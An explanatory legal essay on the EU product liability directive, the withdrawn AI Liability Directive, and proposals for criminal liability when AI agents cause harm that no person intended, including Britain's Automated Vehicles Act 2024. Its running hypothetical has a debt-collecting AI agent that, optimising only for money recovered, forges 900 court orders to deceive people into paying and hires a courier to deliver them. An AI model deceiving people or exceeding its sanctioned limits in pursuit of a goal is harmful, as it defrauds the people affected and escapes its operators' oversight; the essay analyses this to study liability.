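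Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence because some of them think it leaves victims with too little protection. A state may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the state must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

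The case for removing the defence is that manufacturers can spread the loss. If each of the four injuries costs €100,000, together they cost €2 per robot per year, whereas with the defence each family bears €100,000. The objection is that the company cannot know the €2 figure in advance, so an insurer would charge extra for the uncertainty, and a small company might not get cover at all. Liability also cannot make engineers more careful about a defect that nobody could find, although it would give companies a reason to pay for research into better tests.

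### The AI Liability Directive, and what its withdrawal leaves out

The new rules cover manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but not people who only use a product. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against users. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, required them to presume that the defendant's carelessness had led to what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

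National law therefore still governs these claims. If the delivery company in the flood example had bought its robots from another firm, the burned residents could sue the manufacturer under the new directive, but not the delivery company. French law makes whoever controls an object liable for the harm it causes, without proof of carelessness. In Germany the residents would generally have to prove that the delivery company was careless, and the company might hold the only record of what its operator saw.

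The gap is wider for losses that the directive excludes, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial harm. A job applicant rejected by faulty software would have to rely on discrimination, data protection or negligence law. Victims of physical injury lose less from the withdrawal, because they can usually look for a defect and sue the manufacturer. But if the product was safe enough and its user deployed it badly, the victims have only the national claim.

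### Which countries are ready

By early December 2026, at least four of the 27 member states had adopted the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. The Dutch and Slovak bills were then in parliament and on course to pass in the autumn, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had taken no known public steps. Germany adopted its law in October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

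Article 3 bars member states from giving victims more or less protection than the directive does, except where the directive lets them choose. Reed Smith and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, still found several differences in member states' laws and draft laws.

| State | Difference |
|---|---|
| Finland (draft) | No development-risk defence; a lower threshold for presuming a defect or causation; courts cannot order new documents |
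| Sweden (draft) | Keeps the defence; a lower threshold for the same presumptions |
| Denmark (draft) | Keeps the defence; distributors must disprove their own carelessness; courts can order new documents |
| Germany (bill) | Keeps the defence, except for products of genetic engineering |
| Hungary (adopted) | Keeps the defence but limits it for medicines |

The manufacturer of the robot with the one-in-a-billion fault would therefore have to pay compensation in Finland, while in Germany it could at least argue the defence. Finland is allowed to exclude the defence because it already did so under the old directive. The lower thresholds in Finland and Sweden are more doubtful, since the directive does not expressly let states choose them. Finland's limit on disclosure also seems to conflict with the recital on new documents, although recitals do not bind courts as articles do.

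Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) raises the possibility of forum shopping, in which claimants sue in the country whose rules favour them most. EU law limits this by usually applying the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. A German family could not rely on the Finnish rule on undiscoverable defects simply by suing in Helsinki. But courts follow their own procedure, so where the family sues could affect how much evidence it gets.

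In countries that miss the deadline, the old national laws remain in force. A victim cannot enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording permits, which may be enough to treat software as a product but not to create a new presumption. A victim who loses compensation because of the delay may be able to claim it from the state. The Commission can also take late states to court, but it first sends a formal letter and normally gives them two months to reply. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission sent such letters over several other directives in September.

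## Proposals for criminal liability when no person intended the harm

Under the European directive, a company can owe compensation for a defect that nobody knew about, but most serious crimes require proof of what somebody knew or wanted. AI agents can now do things that would be crimes if a person did them, even when nobody wanted the result. Lawyers disagree about whether to punish the software, the company behind it or nobody.

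### A fraud without a fraudster

Suppose a software firm in Leeds sells an AI agent that collects overdue gym fees. The firm trained it to maximise the money it recovers within 30 days. Its rules forbid insults, threats of violence and calls at night, but nobody thought to forbid posing as a court. The agent learns that people pay faster when a letter looks official, and over one weekend it sends 900 forged court orders. Two hundred people pay a total of £60,000, and some of them never owed anything.

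A human debt collector who did this would be guilty of fraud, which in English law requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. Nobody at the firm or the gyms knew about the letters until Monday, so no human had that state of mind. The agent sent the letters to get money, but it is not a legal person. Proving that the firm was careless would not help the prosecutor, because even gross carelessness is not enough for fraud. The same is true of theft and most hacking offences. The gap in liability is smaller when somebody dies, because English, American and German law all have a form of homicide based on carelessness.

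Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a similar case in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook considers four possible defendants in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the twenty combinations, where the user asked for the crime. Ten depend on what the defendant knew or should have known, and in nine the defendant is not liable. This count exaggerates the gap in liability, because the defendant in five of those nine is the software itself. Krook also finds the agent's developer not liable for the pyramid scheme because the developer did not foresee the agent's behaviour, although for a crime of negligence it would be enough that the developer should have foreseen it.

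### Hallevy's three models

In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, set out three ways to assign criminal liability for what an AI system does. Later writers have mostly started from them.

**Perpetration through another** is an existing legal doctrine that would treat the AI as an innocent instrument, like a child whom a thief sends through a window. Krook cites an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she unknowingly gave to their child. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child although he had meant to kill his wife. Under this doctrine, a manager in Leeds who had told the agent to forge court orders would be guilty. It does not cover the actual case, because nobody was using the agent to commit a fraud.

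**Natural and probable consequence** covers programmers and users who did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it. Hallevy distinguishes between people who planned no crime, who can be guilty only of an offence of negligence, and people who planned one crime when the AI system committed another. The designers in Leeds planned no crime, so they are not guilty of fraud. If they had told the agent to invent late fees and it had gone on to forge court orders, Hallevy would hold them responsible for the forgeries too.

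English law might not, because in 2016 the UK Supreme Court rejected the rule Krook relies on. Under that rule, from a 1985 decision, it was enough that an accomplice foresaw the further crime as a possibility. Foresight is now only evidence that the accomplice intended to help.

**Direct liability** treats the AI itself as the offender. Hallevy defines the mental element by function, so knowledge means taking in and processing information, and intent means having a goal and acting to achieve it. By this definition the gym agent is probably guilty, since its training data contained plenty about what a court order is and it forged the orders so that people would pay. Hallevy proposes equivalents for the usual punishments, such as deletion for the death penalty and a period out of use for prison. Humans can still be liable, because a court can combine this model with the other two, but convicting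 the agent would not establish whether the designers had been careless.

### Objections to punishing an AI system

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that no legal system that has ruled on the matter treats AI as a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. Giannini, in *United States Report on Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI*, found no attempt by Congress, up to April 2022, to give AI that status. Sachoulidou (2024) objects on moral grounds in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, arguing that blame requires self-awareness and free judgement, which current systems lack.

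The usual reply is that courts convict companies, which have no self-awareness either. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of legal person. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, but it creates companies as persons because this is a convenient way to organise the rights and duties of the people behind them. Punishing the gym agent would require only the corporate kind of personhood, so the test would be whether putting the agent on trial had a useful effect on the humans behind it, not whether the agent was conscious.

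*Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, covers harms that a court cannot trace to any human's criminal conduct. Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing the AI for these harms would be coherent. A court could attribute a human's state of mind to the AI, as it does with companies, apply an offence that requires no mental element, or accept a functional definition of mental states like Hallevy's. They also argue that punishment could deter developers and owners, who would not want to lose a valuable system, and would publicly condemn the wrong done to the victims.

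Abbott and Sarch still conclude that the law should not convict AI systems of crimes. Doing so would require radical legal changes, and it may lead people to think that AI systems deserve rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans and wider civil liability, including a designated person responsible for each system.

The deterrence argument also works as well without prosecuting the software. Suppose that skipping a £100,000 test raises the chance of a crime like the forged letters by 4 percentage points, that every such crime leads to a conviction, and that the agent is worth £5 million. If a conviction meant deleting the agent, skipping the test would cost the firm £200,000 on average, so it would run the test. A £5 million fine on the firm would give it the same incentive, and nobody would have to decide whether a program can be dishonest.

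Courts would also face the practical problem of deciding what to punish. Krook points out that if a court shuts down one copy of an agent, the user can open another, while shutting down the whole model also removes every copy that caused no harm. Some scholars propose giving each agent an identity, or grouping a user's agents into a kind of corporation with assets that a court could take. Taking those assets would help compensate victims, but so would insurance.

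*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) surveys critics whose main fear is that an AI "person" would shield its makers from liability. The firm in Leeds could put the agent into a separate company with £1,000 in the bank, let a court convict it, and start again. Supporters would respond by requiring insurance and keeping humans liable for egregious conduct. But a designer who overlooked something would rarely have behaved egregiously, so even with these safeguards, the law would put less pressure on the people who made the mistake.

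### What a company knows

Companies are the obvious alternative, because they can pay fines and change how they work, but it is hard to establish a company's state of mind. The American rules that attribute employees' crimes and combined knowledge to their company would not make the firm in Leeds guilty, because no employee committed fraud and the employees together knew nothing about the letters on Sunday.

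Krook explains that, when deciding whether a company was guilty of a crime, British courts traditionally looked only at the few people who formed its "controlling mind and will". Since December 2023, the crimes of senior managers have also counted if the offence is an economic one, such as fraud. This makes it easier to convict a large company when a regional director commits fraud, but it has no effect when the harm comes from an oversight, because a senior manager must still have committed a crime.

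An Australian theory called systems intentionality locates a company's purpose in its procedures rather than in any individual's mind. Krook would use it to treat an AI developer with a poor safety culture and little testing as reckless. The leading case, *Productivity Partners* (2024), was a civil case about unconscionable conduct by a college that had dropped enrolment checks it knew protected vulnerable students. The firm in Leeds, by contrast, never had a check on forged documents to remove. Its procedures show that it wanted money quickly, which is evidence that it was careless about how the agent would get it. But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the firm's failure to run a test that nobody had thought of is poor evidence that it was aware.

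Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The prosecutor does not have to identify a guilty individual. A company organised like Uber's self-driving unit, without a safety plan or a safety manager, would risk prosecution for this offence in Britain.

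### Offences of failing to prevent harm

Since September 2025, a large organisation in Britain has been criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The organisation need not have known about the fraud, which suits the gym case. But the offence requires that somebody else committed fraud, and an "associate" has to be a person, so even a large firm would escape liability because its AI agent was not human.

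Parliament could close this gap by making it an offence to fail to prevent an AI system from doing what would be fraud if a person did it knowingly. The trial would then examine the firm's procedures, such as whether it had listed the ways a debt collector might cheat and whether anybody had read a sample of the letters before they went out. Designers who had looked hard and still missed something would have a defence, unlike those who never looked. This resembles Zhou's duty to gather information about possible dangers, except that the company would have to prove its own diligence. Fraud by humans is an old and well-studied problem, but for new AI failures, a small firm might learn which procedures were reasonable only at its trial.

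Sachoulidou discusses going further and punishing the danger itself. A legislature could make it a crime to release an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards, whether or not harm followed. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused a particular harm, which is often the hardest part, but the designer's guilt would depend on which safeguards counted as sufficient. Sachoulidou favours regulation, though she acknowledges that such offences could hold back useful systems and lead to too much criminal law, and accepts that an honest legal system must sometimes leave a gap and convict nobody.

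### Britain's named company

Self-driving cars are the only field where legislators have turned theory into detailed rules. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" is a person in position to take control while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives.

Suppose such a car is on a motorway near Leicester while the man in the driving seat watches a film. Its designers trained it to recognise vehicles and pedestrians but overlooked horses. A horse has escaped from a trailer, and its owner is running after it. The software classifies both as a patch of shadow, and the car hits and kills the owner.

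The man is not guilty of dangerous or careless driving. He must prove that he was the user-in-charge and that the car had not issued a takeover request whose required response period had expired. If that period had expired, he would normally be responsible for the driving from then on. However, he would keep his immunity if the death resulted from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who does not respond. Once he produces enough evidence of that, the prosecutor must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

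Under the British rule, the car's user would lose his immunity if he tampered with the car so that it drove itself where it was not authorised to, but not if he made an honest mistake about where it may do so. At Key Largo, George McGee was able to switch on Autopilot on a road Tesla had not designed it for, and he bore two thirds of the blame. The British rule would hold the designers responsible for that kind of mistake.

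Neither McGee nor Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe would have been immune under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A car does not travel "autonomously" under the Act if somebody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, as both were supposed to do. The Act protects people who are allowed to look away, and leaves the law for safety drivers and users of ordinary driver assistance largely unchanged.

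Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for keeping it safe and law-abiding. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's review, describes this as responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A public register names the company, so people don't have to work out which supplier to approach. Driverless taxis also need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic offence by the car.

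That responsibility is mostly regulatory, and the safety crimes are narrower than one might expect:

- The company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds it, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or suffers serious injury.
- Senior managers, and the individual whom the company names as responsible for its information, can also be guilty.
- A user-in-charge commits an offence by using a car in an obviously dangerous state, and faces up to life imprisonment if that causes a death.
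- Running a car with nobody in control and no licensed oversight is an offence, again with a maximum of life if it kills.

In the case of the overlooked horse, the company could lose its authorisation but would not have committed any of these crimes. It probably would have committed one if a tester had reported that the software could not detect horses and the company had left this out of its safety file. Britain has written into law the approach American prosecutors took to Cruise, punishing concealment and leaving design to the regulator. A company could still be convicted of corporate manslaughter in a gross case.

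A less noticed change in the Act might apply directly to design. The Act extends an older offence of fitting or supplying defective or unsuitable vehicle parts to cover software, and installing software now counts as fitting a part. Parliament wrote the original offence for mechanical parts, and a court would have to decide how far it covers an update that nobody knew was dangerous.

### France and Singapore

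France changed its road code by a government order in April 2021. Drivers are not liable for offences committed while an automated system controls the car within its conditions of use, but they must stay ready to take over and must respond to police and emergency vehicles. The manufacturer is criminally liable if the car kills or injures somebody during that time and the manufacturer was at fault.

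This is much harsher on an oversight than the British scheme. Under the French penal code, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company of involuntary homicide, but an individual who contributed only indirectly can be convicted only for a more serious fault. The company that overlooked horses could therefore be guilty even if none of its engineers was. The prosecutor would still have to show that somebody who represented the company was at fault, and that a careful manufacturer would have thought of horses.

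In 2018, a Singapore government committee reviewing the penal code drafted two offences that would cover all AI, not only cars. The first would impose up to a year in prison on anyone who rashly or negligently makes, alters or uses a computer program so as to endanger life or safety. The second would apply to anyone in charge of a program likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance to the public" who knowingly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

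The forged court orders put nobody's life at risk, so the endangerment offence would not cover them. The offence for people in charge of a program would, but only from Monday, when the firm found out and could have stopped the agent. The wording of that offence is very broad, because it covers annoyance and most software annoys someone. In 2021 a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law suggested another possibility based on workplace safety law, under which whoever is best placed to control a system must take all reasonably practicable measures to avoid harm. The committee advised the government to study the subject further.

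| | Britain | France | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is immune | The user-in-charge, for the car's driving | The driver, while the system is in control and within its conditions of use | Nobody in particular |
| Who answers for the system | A registered company, mainly to the regulator | The manufacturer, in a criminal court if it was at fault | Whoever made, used or had charge of the program |
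| Is a careless oversight that kills a crime? | Only if gross, under the general law | Yes, for the company | Yes, under the 2018 draft |
| In force? | Not fully | Yes, since September 2022 | No, only proposals |

The immunity in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. The minister cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and the government has aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

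### Using the software as evidence

Some recent proposals would keep the existing crimes and change how prosecutors prove them. Bhatt (2025), in *Crimes in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the idea of applying product-quality rules and negligence law together to AI-related crime. In the gym case, a court would use the first to measure the agent against a safety standard and the second to examine what its designers did. Bhatt concludes that the existing rules are not effective enough for this, partly because the technology is complex and precedents are lacking, and calls for a global system with strict safety standards. Combining the two would help most where a safety standard already existed. It would also need a limit that civil law does not, because a criminal court that borrowed both tests unchanged would convict people for ordinary mistakes.

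Mukherjee and Chang made a more specific proposal, "operational agency", in March 2026. They reject personhood for AI, but would let courts examine an AI system's behaviour as if it were an agent's to learn about the humans who shaped it. Courts would treat the goals the system was built to pursue as evidence of intent, what it could predict as evidence of what its makers should have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. A separate diagram would trace what each developer, deployer or user contributed.

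In the gym case, an investigator would begin with the scoring rule, which rewarded only money. Since nobody built the agent to deceive, Mukherjee and Chang would probably treat that rule as a sign of negligence or recklessness. The investigator would then read the logs. Suppose that before sending each letter the agent had recorded a 90% chance that the recipient would take it for a real court order, and that nobody at the firm read the logs. The firm could hardly argue that the deception was unforeseeable when its own product had recorded that prediction 900 times.

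The argument is a good one in a negligence case, and all five of Mukherjee and Chang's detailed applications come from outside criminal law. It does not prove fraud, because an unread log shows what the firm could have known, and dishonesty depends on what somebody did know. The argument also becomes too strong when they apply it to training data. A language model's training data describes nearly every crime and accident on record, so if developers are taken to know everything in that data, none of their oversights could ever be innocent. Logged warnings about the system's own conduct are much fairer evidence, although a company might respond by keeping fewer logs unless the law required them.

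### Agents that hire people

Krook argues that software no longer needs a robot to do physical harm, because an agent with a payment card can hire people through ordinary freelance sites or RentAHuman, a platform built for agents to do so. In February 2026, one agent advertised there for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user at a club in Barcelona.

Suppose the gym agent pays a courier £20 to deliver its forged orders by hand. The courier believes they are genuine and, like Saunders's wife, is innocent. The law would normally treat whoever gave the instructions as the offender, but here a program gave them, and the humans behind it didn't know about the forgery either. The designers' oversight is now larger, because they gave the agent money and access to strangers without considering what it might ask those strangers to do. An agent can also divide a plan among workers so that each sees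 only a harmless part. A courier who suspected something and chose not to ask would be more likely than the designers to be convicted, much as prosecutors in Tempe charged the nearest human.

Krook proposes several offences. Users who deliberately bypass an AI system's safeguards would commit a crime of intent, and users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that have become common knowledge. Krook also suggests a rule modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. A user who released an agent known to be dangerous would be liable in the same way. Krook admits that this rule would not cover an agent that had never misbehaved before, as is usual in a first accident.

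By analogy with the rules on chemical pollution, Krook wants developers to face strict liability offences where an agent endangers society as a whole. An agent that disabled a water supply would qualify, but the forged letters would be too minor. Prosecutors would not have to prove what anybody knew, and developers would have a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers. Krook concedes that after more than twenty years of research nobody can make a model fully resistant to misuse, so some developers would be convicted of failing to do something that is not yet possible. A designer who overlooked the danger would also be guilty of the same offence as one who saw it and carried on, and courts could distinguish between them only in sentencing.
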